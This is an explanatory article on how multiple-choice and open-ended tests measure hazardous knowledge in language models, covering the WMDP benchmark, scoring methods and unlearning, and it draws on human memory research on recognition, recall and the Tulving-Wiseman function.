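# Recognition and recall in tests of hazardous knowledge in language models

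## What it means for a model to know something hazardous

Before releasing a large language model, developers commonly test its knowledge of subjects that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Some of the tests are multiple-choice exams, and others require the model to write its answer. The two formats can give different results for the same model, as an example using a harmless fact shows.

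The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A tester could check whether a model knows this in four ways. The tester could ask where Oasis first played and list four clubs, including the Boardwalk. The tester could instead supply a passage on the band's history that stops just before the club's name, and let the model finish the sentence. The tester could also ask the question alone, with no options or passage, or ask for an account of the band's early years and see whether the model mentions the Boardwalk. The example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using multiple-choice questions, unfinished passages and questions alone. The strongest models could supply nearly every fact when given the passage. But for more than a quarter of the facts, they could not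 reliably answer questions without the passage or extra computation before answering.

Psychologists distinguish three abilities that are relevant here. *Recognition* is identifying the correct answer when it is shown, as in the list of four clubs. *Cued recall* is producing an answer that is not shown, from a specific question or hint. The passage and the bare question both test cued recall, though the passage gives far more information. *Free recall* is producing what one knows about a subject given only its name or a goal, as in the request for the band's early history.

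Tests of models fall into two types, which correspond to recognition and recall. In a *selected-response test*, such as a multiple-choice exam or a multiple-response exam (where several options may be right), the test-taker chooses from given options. The wrong options are called *distractors*. In a *generative test*, the test-taker must produce the answer, and a person or another model grades it. A generative test with pointed questions measures cued recall. Only an open request, or a long task in which the model has to work out what is relevant, comes close to free recall. Some evaluations use both types. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, combines 3,773 four-option questions in biology and chemistry with 200 open-ended queries.

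Published work uses the term "recall" loosely. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a safety report on one of Amazon's models, describes a set of four-option questions as a measure of "hazardous-knowledge recall", although that format tests recognition. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "recall" only for free recall.

### How a model stores a fact

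A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it predicts the next word from the text so far, rather than in a list it can consult. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions, and the model picks up facts as a by-product. For example, it predicts passages about Oasis better if its parameters somehow link the band to the club. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term *parametric memory* for facts that a model can retrieve from its parameters without searching outside sources. How much a model can retrieve depends on its size and on how often a topic came up in training. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a fitted S-shaped function of those two quantities accounted for about 60% of the variation in 16 models' recall of scholarly references.

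A language model may answer a question about a fact correctly in one format and fail in another. Early researchers described language models as knowledge bases, in which every query about a fact draws on the same entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models work that way. They put 230 simple facts, such as France's capital being Paris, into six formats, including multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and tested an open model called OLMo on them at 105 snapshots of its training. If each fact had a single entry, a model that had acquired a fact in one format should have it in every other format it could already handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could check, it did not. They then searched trained models for the components behind particular facts. In one set of results, disabling a small group of components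 cut performance on one fact in one format by between 29% and 89%, while performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

Facts that a model first learned in a format that required it to produce the answer generally appeared in the other formats too, but the reverse did not hold. This matters for hazard testing because a model that can state a fact can usually also recognize it, while recognizing a fact is only weak evidence that the model can state it.

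These results are also a reason to use the vocabulary of memory with care. "Recognition" and "recall" describe what a test-taker can do under given conditions and don't imply that a model remembers as people do. Calderon and colleagues compare their results to the tip-of-the-tongue state in people, but they claim only functional parallels, not that models have human-like cognitive processes. Hazard exams also differ from many laboratory studies of people, in which recognition means judging whether one has met an item before, such as a word on a list studied ten minutes ago. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) copied that design, comparing the probabilities that models gave to sentences they had studied and to new ones. A hazard exam has no study phase. The model has to pick the true option, and it may do so by knowledge, by inference or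 from a hint in the wording.

### How a model's answer becomes a score

At each step a model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. Testers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying. For a question x and an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on:

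log P(answer | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

In a generative test, the model writes its answer from these probabilities, either by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding) or by drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probability (sampling). In a selected-response test, the model need not write anything, because the tester can read the probabilities and compare them. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this.

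| Method | What the model receives | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | The question alone | The probability of each club's name, one at a time |
| Lettered scoring | The question and the four clubs, labelled A to D | The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D |
| Hybrid scoring | The question and the four clubs, without labels | The probability of each club's name |

A model's score can differ widely from how often it would produce the right answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, given only the question about Oasis, a model assigns a probability of 2% to the Boardwalk, the right answer, and 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% to the three distractors. It assigns another 30% to a more famous club that isn't among the options. Cloze scoring marks the model correct because 2% is the highest of the four. Qian and colleagues also describe two finer measures. The first is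 the right answer's share of the total probability assigned to the four options, which is 56% here. The second is the plain probability of the right answer, which is 2%, so a user who sampled the model's answer to the bare question would get the Boardwalk about once in fifty tries.

Cloze scoring therefore falls between recognition and recall, because the tester chooses among options that the model never receives together. It favors short answers, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and it also favors phrases that are common regardless of the question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) gave an early account of the second bias, in which an option can score well because its wording is common in English rather than because it is a likely answer. Testers correct for these biases by dividing the score by the answer's length or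 by adjusting for how probable the answer is without the question.

Lettered scoring avoids both problems, but it requires a model to connect an answer with its label, which small models often do poorly. Qian and colleagues found cloze scoring more informative for small models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The choice of method can determine which model scores highest. When they scored six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in this and several other respects, the rankings largely reversed.

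Choosing an answer is inherently easier than producing one, whatever the scoring method. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that checking an answer requires a decision among very few tokens, whereas writing one requires getting a whole sequence right from the full vocabulary. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. Their checking task was a yes-or-no question, which is similar but not identical to choosing among four answers in a multiple-choice exam.

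### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

In model evaluations, hazardous knowledge means information that would help someone make or use a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a cyberattack. A public test containing dangerous questions and their answers would give readers that information, so testers mostly use proxy questions. These are safe to publish, and the ability to answer them tends to go along with hazardous knowledge.

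*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI led the work, with a consortium of academics and technical consultants. They objected that developers kept existing tests private, so outsiders could not use them to study how to reduce the risk, and that each test covered only a few specific routes to harm. They designed WMDP to be public, broad and automatically scored. It cost over $200,000 to develop.

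WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biosecurity and 408 on chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the first release, gives a total of 4,157.) An average over the whole set would be mostly a cybersecurity score, and evaluators tend to report the parts separately.

Specialists first set out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about knowledge that was a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the dangerous kind. If the secret were a recipe for cheese soufflé, a precursor question might be how to separate eggs, a neighbour question might be about another baked egg dish, and a component question might be about the white sauce at the base. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. In biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question revealed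 anything sensitive. Lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

Li and colleagues built WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to test *unlearning*, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model so that even a user who gets past its refusals can't obtain it. The questions lean towards attack because removing defensive knowledge would hurt legitimate users. A successful unlearning method should lower a model's WMDP score to 25%, the score expected from guessing, without reducing its general knowledge. Their own method, RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it stable on ordinary text. It lowered Yi-34B's score on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, and its score on a general-knowledge exam by two points. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

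WMDP is still used both to test unlearning methods and to evaluate models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part to describe a new model, but cautions that the score reflects relevant knowledge and is not a direct test of the ability to make a weapon. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) thought many of the questions were science-quiz material, perhaps because the designers had unlearning in mind more than laboratory practice. Later researchers also found that clues in the options, such as their length, give the answer away.

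Li and colleagues score WMDP by the lettered method, taking whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability. This always yields an answer, even from a model that would have refused the question or admitted ignorance in conversation. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces of that knowledge together in the right order. The claim about low scores assumes that a model that cannot pick out an answer could not produce it either. This is plausible for an ordinary trained model, but less plausible for one that someone has deliberately altered, since Elhelo and colleagues warn that removing a fact in one question format may leave it intact in others.

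### From a score to a decision

Scores like these matter most when they are used in a *deployment gate*, a rule that makes release, or release without extra safeguards, depend on evaluation results. Ho and Berg describe how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 because, after testing, it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted such weapons. By their count, closed questions with automatic grading, such as those in WMDP, then made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

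The kind of knowledge a misuser needs from a model depends on what they already know. Someone who already has four candidate answers needs a model that can only recognise the right one, but few people are in that position. Someone stuck on a specific problem needs cued recall. A novice who has a goal but doesn't know what to ask relies on the model's free recall, the ability that multiple-choice exams are furthest from measuring. Choosing a test to gate deployment also involves practical trade-offs. Selected-response tests are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare across models. Generative tests are closer to what a misuser would do, but someone has to grade the answers, and a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance.

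## What experiments on human memory found

People, like models, usually do better when they can choose an answer than when they have to produce one. But experiments in the 1960s and 1970s showed that people can recall words they fail to recognize, and that their performance on either test depends on the hints it gives them and on how they learned the material. Recognition is therefore not simply an easier test of the same memory. Several ideas that researchers now apply to language models come from this work, although most of it concerned lists of words learned minutes earlier.

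### Availability and accessibility

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, asked why someone who has just heard a list of familiar words can repeat only some of them. The missing words might be gone from memory, or they might still be stored but hard to retrieve. Distinguishing these possibilities required two groups of people who learned the same list in the same way and differed only in the test they took.

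They played recorded lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analyzed the results of 929 of them. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, in categories of one, two or four words. The recording gave each category's name before its words, such as "crimes" before *treason* and *theft*. The students knew they had to remember only the words, but not what kind of test would follow. Half of each class then got a sheet of blank numbered lines (free recall), and the other half got a sheet with the category names on it (cued recall).

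The students with category names recalled more words from every list, though for one of the shortest lists the difference was small enough to be chance. The gap was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where the names raised the average from about 16 words to about 35, a gain of 126%. Some of this could have been guesswork, since a student who sees "crimes" may write *theft* without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest reliable gap, where students with category names wrote down 3.1 more words on average than students without them. Based on norms for the words people produce when given a category, guessing would have made only 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the students with category names averaged 1.7 more correct words.

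Tulving and Pearlstone called information *available* if it is stored in memory, and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the given conditions. Both groups had learned the same lists in the same way, so the same words must have been available to both, but the students without category names could not retrieve some of them. A failure to recall something is therefore poor evidence that it is missing from memory.

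The category names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed entirely. Once students remembered any word from a category, they remembered as many of its words without the name as with it, an average of 2.32 in the lists that had more than one word per category. A person given no cue can therefore give a full account of some parts of what they know and leave out other parts entirely.

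Accessibility also changes from one moment to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people studied a list and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half of the words appeared in all three attempts. Accessibility also depends on how the material is organized. In experiments published a few years after Tulving and Pearlstone's, people recalled two to three times as many words when they had seen them arranged in a hierarchy of categories. The benefit was smaller on recognition tests.

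Tulving and Pearlstone compared two kinds of recall because they thought a comparison between recognition and recall would be hard to interpret. A recognition test supplies the whole word and requires only a decision about it, which may take less information than producing the word. Someone who recognizes an answer but can't recall it may have all of it in memory and be unable to find it, or may have just enough in memory to tell the answer from the alternatives. The same ambiguity arises when a model does well on a multiple-choice exam and badly on open questions.

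Clinicians still rely on comparing recognition with recall. *Optimizing Cognitive Assessment Outcome Measures for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that some memory tests add a recognition round to help identify patients who have trouble with retrieval, because these patients may do better on it than on delayed free recall. The recognition round helps patients with Alzheimer's disease less, because they have difficulty consolidating the words.

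### Generate-and-recognize theory

According to an influential early theory, people recall something in two steps, first searching memory for candidates and then recognizing the right one. A recognition test removes the need for the search, which would explain why people find it easier than recall. A good cue would help recall by narrowing the search. Walter Kintsch, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower, developed versions of this generate-and-recognize theory in the early 1970s.

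The strong form of the theory holds that recognizing a word is part of recalling it, so it predicts that people can recognize every word they can recall. Riefer and Batchelder (1995), in *A multinomial modeling analysis of the recognition-failure paradigm*, express this as a conditional probability, where the share of recalled words that people also recognize should be 1.

People sometimes fail to recognize words they can recall. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they could go through the list perfectly twice. They then took a recognition test on the second word of each pair and missed about 10% of the words they had just recalled.

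Tulving and Donald Thomson followed this in 1973 with a more elaborate experiment. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe its four stages:

1. Participants studied pairs of weakly related words, such as *whisky* and WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals, and the instructions mentioned that its partner might help them later.
2. They then saw a new word, such as *lake*, with a strong link to the target but to a different sense of it. They wrote down six words that it brought to mind, and often the target was among them.
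3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they recognized from the pairs.
4. They saw the original partner, *whisky*, and tried to recall the word that went with it.

In the last stage participants recalled 63% of the targets, but in the stage before they had recognized only 24% of the targets on their own sheets. Someone could write *water*, fail to recognize it, and then recall it when given *whisky*. This was hard to reconcile with the theory because participants had carried out its two steps, search and recognition, separately in the second and third stages, and recognition had failed even though the search had succeeded.

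Tulving and Thomson explained the result with the *encoding specificity principle*. A cue helps someone retrieve a memory only if the information in the cue became part of that memory when it formed. People who learned WATER beside *whisky* stored it as something to drink. *Whisky* helps them retrieve that memory, while the word *water*, prompted by *lake*, brings to mind something to swim in. In an earlier experiment, people studied words beside weakly related partners. The words' strongest associates helped them no more than having no cue at all, if they had not seen those associates during study.

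The physical setting can act as a cue in the same way. In 1975 Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had divers learn words either underwater or on land, and the divers recalled more words in the setting where they had learned them. On a recognition test the setting made no difference. One explanation is that people use their surroundings as a cue only when they lack a better one, and a recognition test gives them the word itself.

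Participants in Tulving and Thomson's experiment failed to recognize some words much more often than others. They recognized *queen*, *bug* and a few others more than half the time, but never *cold*, *light* or *water*. Hannon and Craik tested whether this depended on how closely the two contexts matched in meaning. They paired targets with words that were similar in meaning (*female* and WOMAN), contrasting (*man* and WOMAN) or unrelated, and later prompted participants with a similar or a contrasting word. Participants recognized 46% of the targets they had produced when both the partner and the prompt were similar, and 53% when both were contrasting. A contrasting partner followed by a similar prompt lowered this to 32%, as the principle predicts. But a similar partner followed by a contrasting prompt gave 46%, the same as when both were similar. A match in meaning therefore explains part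 of the pattern. Hannon and Craik concluded that recognition also depended on how richly people had processed the word at study.

Psychologists have disputed this principle. James Nairne argues that a match between learning and test helps only because it makes a cue more distinctive. In his view, a cue that has little in common with the original experience can work very well if what they share points to only one memory. If Nairne is right, a test question that resembles the original material may still fail as a cue when it fits many other memories equally well.

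According to a related idea, transfer-appropriate processing, people do well on a test when it requires the same mental operations they used in learning. *Larry Jacoby*, an appreciation of that psychologist's early research, describes this idea as a broadening of encoding specificity, although Tulving resisted it.

### The Tulving-Wiseman function

Supporters of generate-and-recognize theory could weaken it to allow some failures of recognition, so the size of the failures became important. In 1975 Tulving and Wiseman compared results from 12 experiments and found that they lay close to a single curve:

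P(recognized | recalled) = P(recognized) + 0.5 [P(recognized) − P(recognized)²]

Suppose that people recognize 60% of the words they studied. The curve then gives 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6²) = 0.72, so they would recognize 72% of the words they can recall and miss the other 28%. Under the strong form of generate-and-recognize theory, the figure would be 100%. If recognition and recall were unrelated, it would be 60%, the same as for all studied words. The curve therefore describes a fairly weak link between the two.

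By 1993 Lars-Göran Nilsson and John Gardiner had collected 302 data sets from 44 studies. Most fitted the curve well enough for some researchers to call it a psychological law. The exceptions came from experiments in which either people had formed only weak connections between the paired words or the recall cue contained much of the same information as the target.

Douglas Hintzman objected that the regularity was partly an artefact of arithmetic. Suppose, for example, that people recognize 40% of the words and recall 70%. Even if they recall every word they recognize, the recognized words make up only 40/70, or 57%, of the words recalled. If the two tests are unrelated, they make up 40%. Any positive link must therefore give a result between 40% and 57%, whatever is happening in memory. The function gives 52%, and data in such a narrow range will tend to lie near it. Hintzman also argued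 that differences among people and among words within an experiment could move results closer to the function.

Defenders of this line of research answered that they had divided the data from many such experiments, going back to Tulving and Thomson's, and that the subsets had never led to a different conclusion from the full data. Researchers could also adjust for differences among people and words. *Mathematical constraints and the Tulving-Wiseman law* (1993), a rejoinder to Hintzman, presented experimental evidence on the claim that the exceptions were just the cases where the mathematical constraints were looser.

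Riefer and Batchelder thought that both sides had spent too much effort on one way of plotting the data. The function implies that the difference in recall between recognized and unrecognized words should be about half the overall recall rate. When they plotted the same experiments this way, the predicted line accounted for about 5% of the variation, compared with 92% in the usual plot. They also tested 253 data sets that Nilsson and Gardiner had counted as fitting the function, and found that 35% departed from it significantly, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

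This is strong evidence against treating the function as a law, but not against the existence of recognition failures. Riefer and Batchelder regard these failures as a reliable finding, and Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) still describe participants as reliably recalling studied words that they then cannot recognize. However, according to Riefer and Batchelder, most theorists had given up the strong form of generate-and-recognize theory by 1995.

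### Sensitivity, bias and familiarity

A recognition score also depends on how willing someone is to say yes. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from memory. It assumes that every word on a test produces some amount of evidence that it was on the list. Studied words produce more evidence on average than new ones, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the amounts for each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Bias* depends on where the person sets the criterion, the amount of evidence above which they answer "yes".

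With a sensitivity of 1, moving the criterion changes the results a great deal:

| Criterion | Studied words called "old" | New words called "old" |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% |
| Halfway between the averages | 69% | 31% |
| Strict | 50% | 16% |

Memory is the same in every row. Someone who looked only at the middle column would think that the lenient person remembered far more.

A test with two options, one old and one new, removes the criterion, because the person just chooses the option with more evidence behind it. The difference between the two amounts of evidence has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of a correct choice is the area under the standard normal curve below 1/√2, which is 76%. With four options and the same sensitivity, that chance drops to about 55%, because any of the three wrong options could have more evidence behind it than the right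 one.

On this account, a correct choice doesn't imply that the person knows the answer outright. People can score well above chance with only partial information about every item. If knowledge were instead all-or-nothing, a score of 76% on a two-option test would mean that the person knew 52% of the answers and guessed the rest.

Performance on a recognition test depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In one procedure, people study words such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, and many later claim to have seen *sleep*, which was not on the list. In an experiment from *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, participants wrongly recognized 58% of closely related words and 16% of weakly related ones. They made fewer of these errors when they had generated the study words themselves (32%) than when they had read them (43%). A wrong option that is close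 in meaning to what someone has learned can therefore give them much of the evidence for choosing it that a correct answer would.

Many psychologists think that recognition draws on two processes. *Hypergraph-Based Recognition Memory Model for Lifelong Experience* defines *familiarity* as judging whether one has met an item before, and *recollection* as retrieving the things associated with it. Someone who is sure they know a face but can't say from where has familiarity without recollection. Experimenters try to separate the two by asking people whether they remember seeing a word or just know that they saw it. The share of "remember" answers falls over a week and tends to be higher when people are more confident.

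This could also explain Tulving and Thomson's result. To recollect studying *water*, a participant might need to get from *water* back to *whisky*. The later recall test required the opposite step, from *whisky* to *water*, and a person may be able to make one step but not the other.

Researchers still disagree about whether recognition needs two processes, familiarity and recollection, because models with a single scale of evidence can reproduce many of the same results. Either way, the distinction matters in practice for multiple-choice exams, where a test-taker can choose an option because it seems familiar in connection with the subject, yet be unable to say anything else about it.

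### Rare words and old knowledge

Word frequency tends to affect recognition and recall in opposite ways. Popov and Reder (2020) note that many studies have found that people are worse at recognizing common words from a list than rare ones. In free recall, people usually do better with common words, at least when a list consists entirely of common or entirely of rare words. These results suggest that recognition is not just an easier form of recall. If it were, anything that made words harder to recall should also make them harder to recognize.

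Common words have an advantage in recall because they come to mind easily and are easy to connect with one another. One explanation of the recognition result is that people have met common words in so many places that they find it hard to tell whether a given word was on this particular list. *Context-noise* models of memory build on this idea. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* explains that in these models most recognition errors come from the other contexts in which a word has appeared. The models were partly a response to the finding that longer lists reliably reduce the share of words that people recall freely but, in well-controlled experiments, have no such effect on recognition.

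Time also affects the two tests differently. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory for 833 hours in the nineteenth century and found that forgetting is fast at first and then slows. Kahana (2022) gives retention as a power law, a·t⁻ᵇ, where t is the time since learning and a and b are constants. Under this law, retention falls by the same proportion each time t doubles.

Harry Bahrick studied knowledge that people had built up over years, rather than newly learned material like Ebbinghaus's. In *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces* (1975), Bahrick and two colleagues tested 392 high-school graduates on their classmates. More than thirty years after leaving school, people could pick out about 90% of their classmates' portraits from among strangers'. They did much worse when they had to name the person in a portrait, and worse again when they had to list names with no help. In a later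 study, Bahrick tested 733 people who had taken Spanish at school or college. They lost much of it in the first three to six years, then very little for about 25 years. Bahrick called the part that lasts the *permastore*.

Bahrick's results are closer to what an exam measures than those of most list experiments, because participants did not have to remember a particular occasion. They suggest that a wide gap between recognition and recall is normal for knowledge that people learned well but have rarely used since. The portrait test still has the ambiguity that Tulving and Pearlstone pointed out, since a person can tell a classmate from a stranger by familiarity alone.

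### Tip-of-the-tongue and feeling-of-knowing

People often have a sense of what they know even when they can't produce it. In the *tip-of-the-tongue* state, someone is sure that they know a word and feels close to saying it. Roger Brown and David McNeill induced this state in 1966 by reading out definitions of uncommon words, and found that people who were stuck could often give the first letter. Koriat (1995) gives the everyday example of being unable to recall a person's name but feeling convinced that it will come with enough time and effort.

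*Feeling-of-knowing* is a prediction about recognition. An experimenter asks a question and, if the person can't answer, asks how likely they are to recognize the answer in a list. A multiple-choice test then shows whether they were right. People's predictions are better than chance. Koriat (1993) argues that the feeling comes from whatever turns up during the attempt to recall, such as a letter, an association or a related fact, whether or not it is correct, and not from detecting the missing answer in memory. People can also base a prediction on how much they know about the subject. A baseball fan may expect to recognize a player's name without having any trace of it in mind.

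Calderon and colleagues found that models could pick out answers to reversed questions (such as which band first played at the Boardwalk) that they could not produce, and they draw a parallel with feeling-of-knowing. The parallel is loose, because feeling-of-knowing is a judgment people make before they see the options, while this result concerns how models did once they had them. The result is closer to the finding that recognition can succeed where recall fails.

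### From word lists to general knowledge

Psychologists distinguish *episodic* memory, for events in one's own life, from *semantic* memory, which the Noba textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* describes as general knowledge of facts about the world. Most of the experiments above tested episodic memory, but hazard exams test general knowledge, so a finding about lists may not hold for exams. The best evidence on this comes from experiments that repeated the comparison with facts.

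In *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, Muter (1984) gave 24 students a sheet of 96 surnames, half of which belonged to famous people, and asked them to circle those. The students then tried to recall the famous surnames from descriptions such as "Author of The Last of the Mohicans: James Fenimore", for which the answer is *Cooper*. Half of the famous surnames were common, like *Cooper*, and the other half, like *Kierkegaard*, were so unusual that they did not appear in the Toronto telephone directory.

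Muter was testing a revised form of generate-and-recognize theory, which attributed failures of recognition to words having different meanings. *Water* might have one entry in memory as a drink and another as a place to swim, and the recognition and recall tests might lead to different entries. Tulving and a colleague had tried to rule this out by using words with a single dictionary meaning, such as *cactus*, and had still found the usual failures. But even *cactus* might have several entries, because there are many kinds of cactus. A name such as *Kierkegaard* is less open to this objection, because most people have heard of only one person with that name.

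The students recognized common and unusual names about equally often, 46% and 47% of the time. But among the names they could recall, they recognized only 65% of the common ones and 98.6% of the unusual ones. The Tulving-Wiseman function would give about 58% and 60% for these last two rates. Twice in the whole experiment, a student recalled an unusual name that they had not recognized, once Atatürk and once Curie.

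The students circled almost the same share of famous names whether the names were common or unusual, but they also circled 14.9% of the common names that belonged to nobody famous and only 5.4% of the unusual ones. Under the simple bell-curve model of signal detection, these rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.9 for common names and 1.5 for unusual ones, which means the students were considerably better at telling famous from obscure among the unusual names.

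Muter's result shows that recognition can also fail for general knowledge, and suggests that this happens when a name is common. *Cooper* by itself may bring to mind a neighbor or a colleague, while the description leads to the novelist. Tulving's approach can treat this as a difference in how well each cue overlaps with what is in memory, but Muter objected that it doesn't explain why unusual names differ. The experiment used only 24 names of each kind, but the difference between 65% and 98.6% is too large to be due to chance.

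In Muter's recognition test, the students saw the surnames alone, and the helpful description came only in the recall test. A multiple-choice exam gives the description and the options together, as in a question that asks who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans* and lists *Cooper* among four authors. The test-taker has everything the recall test would have provided, plus the answer. A person who could recall the answer should nearly always be able to choose it, unless a distractor misleads them or they misread the question. The well-known failures of recognition therefore give little reason to distrust people's low scores on multiple-choice exams. High scores are a more serious problem because they may reflect familiarity or partial information.

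Rare words are easier to recognize because people have seen common words in many places besides the studied list and can confuse those places with it. This advantage probably does not carry over to hazard exams either, because they have no such list. Frequent exposure to a fact should help in both formats, as it did when models recalled scholarly references.

Signal detection transfers more easily to language models because it doesn't depend on lists or on people. Under lettered scoring, a model has no criterion to set. In conversation, a reluctance to answer lowers its score just as a strict criterion lowers a person's. *Graceful forgetting* (2025), a theoretical account of human memory, treats a memory as a probability distribution. Recognition evaluates the distribution at a given point, and recall draws a sample from it. A language model does have such a distribution over text, so a tester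 can carry out both operations on the same model and compare the results.

The distinction between availability and accessibility needs more care when applied to language models. *When Context Changes* (2026) applies it to models that lose track of information when a later statement in the prompt updates an earlier one. The paper presents this as an analogy with human memory and notes a critical difference: both statements remain fully visible to the model while it works. A person trying to recall a list can no longer see it. The analogy is closer for facts from training, which a model has to retrieve from its parameters.

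Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that a word was available in memory because a better cue brought it out. This assumes that the cue led to the same memory that free recall had missed. The assumption may not hold for models, since Elhelo and colleagues could damage a fact in one question format and leave it almost intact in others. Success with one format may then show only that the fact is available for that format. If a model can choose an answer but not write it, a tester can't assume that a better prompt would bring out the written answer.

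## How well a multiple-choice score measures knowledge

A high score on a multiple-choice exam can reflect knowledge, partial information, clues in the options or luck. Examiners have tried to tell these apart for about a century, often by giving students the same questions with and without options. Researchers now run the same comparison on language models.

### The correction for guessing

Luck is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose that a student knows the answers to a share k of the questions, each with m options, and guesses at random on the rest. The student's expected score is

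p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives the *correction for guessing*:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A score of 62.5% on four-option questions becomes (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.5, or 50%.

Examiners often write the correction as R − W/(m − 1), where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. On an 80-question exam, the same student would have 50 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 50 − 30/3 = 40, or half the questions. The two versions agree as long as the student answers every question. Kanzow and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources and found 21 scoring methods, some of which deduct up to three points for a wrong answer. The standard correction, which they traced to 1924, was the only method under which the relation between knowledge and score did not depend on the number of options.

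Kanzow and colleagues advise examiners to give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and to account for guessing by raising the pass mark. An exam that requires 50% knowledge would then need a pass mark of 60% with five options per question and 75% with two. Correcting the scores themselves for guessing can't change anyone's rank if everyone answers every question, as a model under lettered scoring always does.

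The formula works only if students either know an answer or guess blindly. A student who could rule out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%. The formula would credit that student with knowing a third of the answers, when they knew none outright.

### The same questions with and without options

In *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, Sam and colleagues (2019) gave 50 questions to 1,417 student volunteers at 20 British medical schools. The students first wrote answers of one to five words, then immediately took the same test with five options per question. They scored 21 percentage points higher with the options. On questions they had first answered wrong, they chose the right option 42.7% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing.

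At that rate, a student who could produce half of the answers would score about 71% when given options, assuming they also recognized every answer they could produce. The correction for guessing would lower this only to 64%, because it removes the gain from lucky guesses but not the gain from seeing the answer.

One weakness of this experiment is that the students had already thought about each question before they saw the options. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*. They took 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam, made a copy of each without options, and randomly assigned the two versions to students taking an internal medicine exam that typically counted toward their grades. No student saw the same question in both forms. Three physicians judged 29 questions too ambiguous to grade without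 options. On the other 71, students averaged 80% with options and 65% without.

Blind guessing explains very little of that difference. If many students had guessed at random, some would have chosen each wrong option, but on average only 1% chose the least popular option. Partial knowledge and the relative ease of recognition probably explain much of the rest. The options also help to clarify the question. For example, the right answer to a question about the most appropriate next step in diagnosis was that no further testing was needed. Students without the options could easily have assumed that they had to name a test, so a wrong written answer did not necessarily mean they lacked the knowledge.

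Students did better without the options on 13 of the 71 questions. Mee and colleagues found no clear pattern of unusually tempting distractors in these questions, though earlier researchers had attributed the effect to such distractors.

In *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023) combined 102 studies covering a wide range of tests and found that test-takers scored an average of 0.65 standard deviations higher when they could choose from options.

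### Why ranks can agree when scores differ

The two formats nevertheless tend to rank students similarly. Michael Rodriguez combined the published correlations between them in 2003. Hift (2014) reports in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* that the average was 0.92 when the two tests used the same questions and 0.85 when they used different ones.

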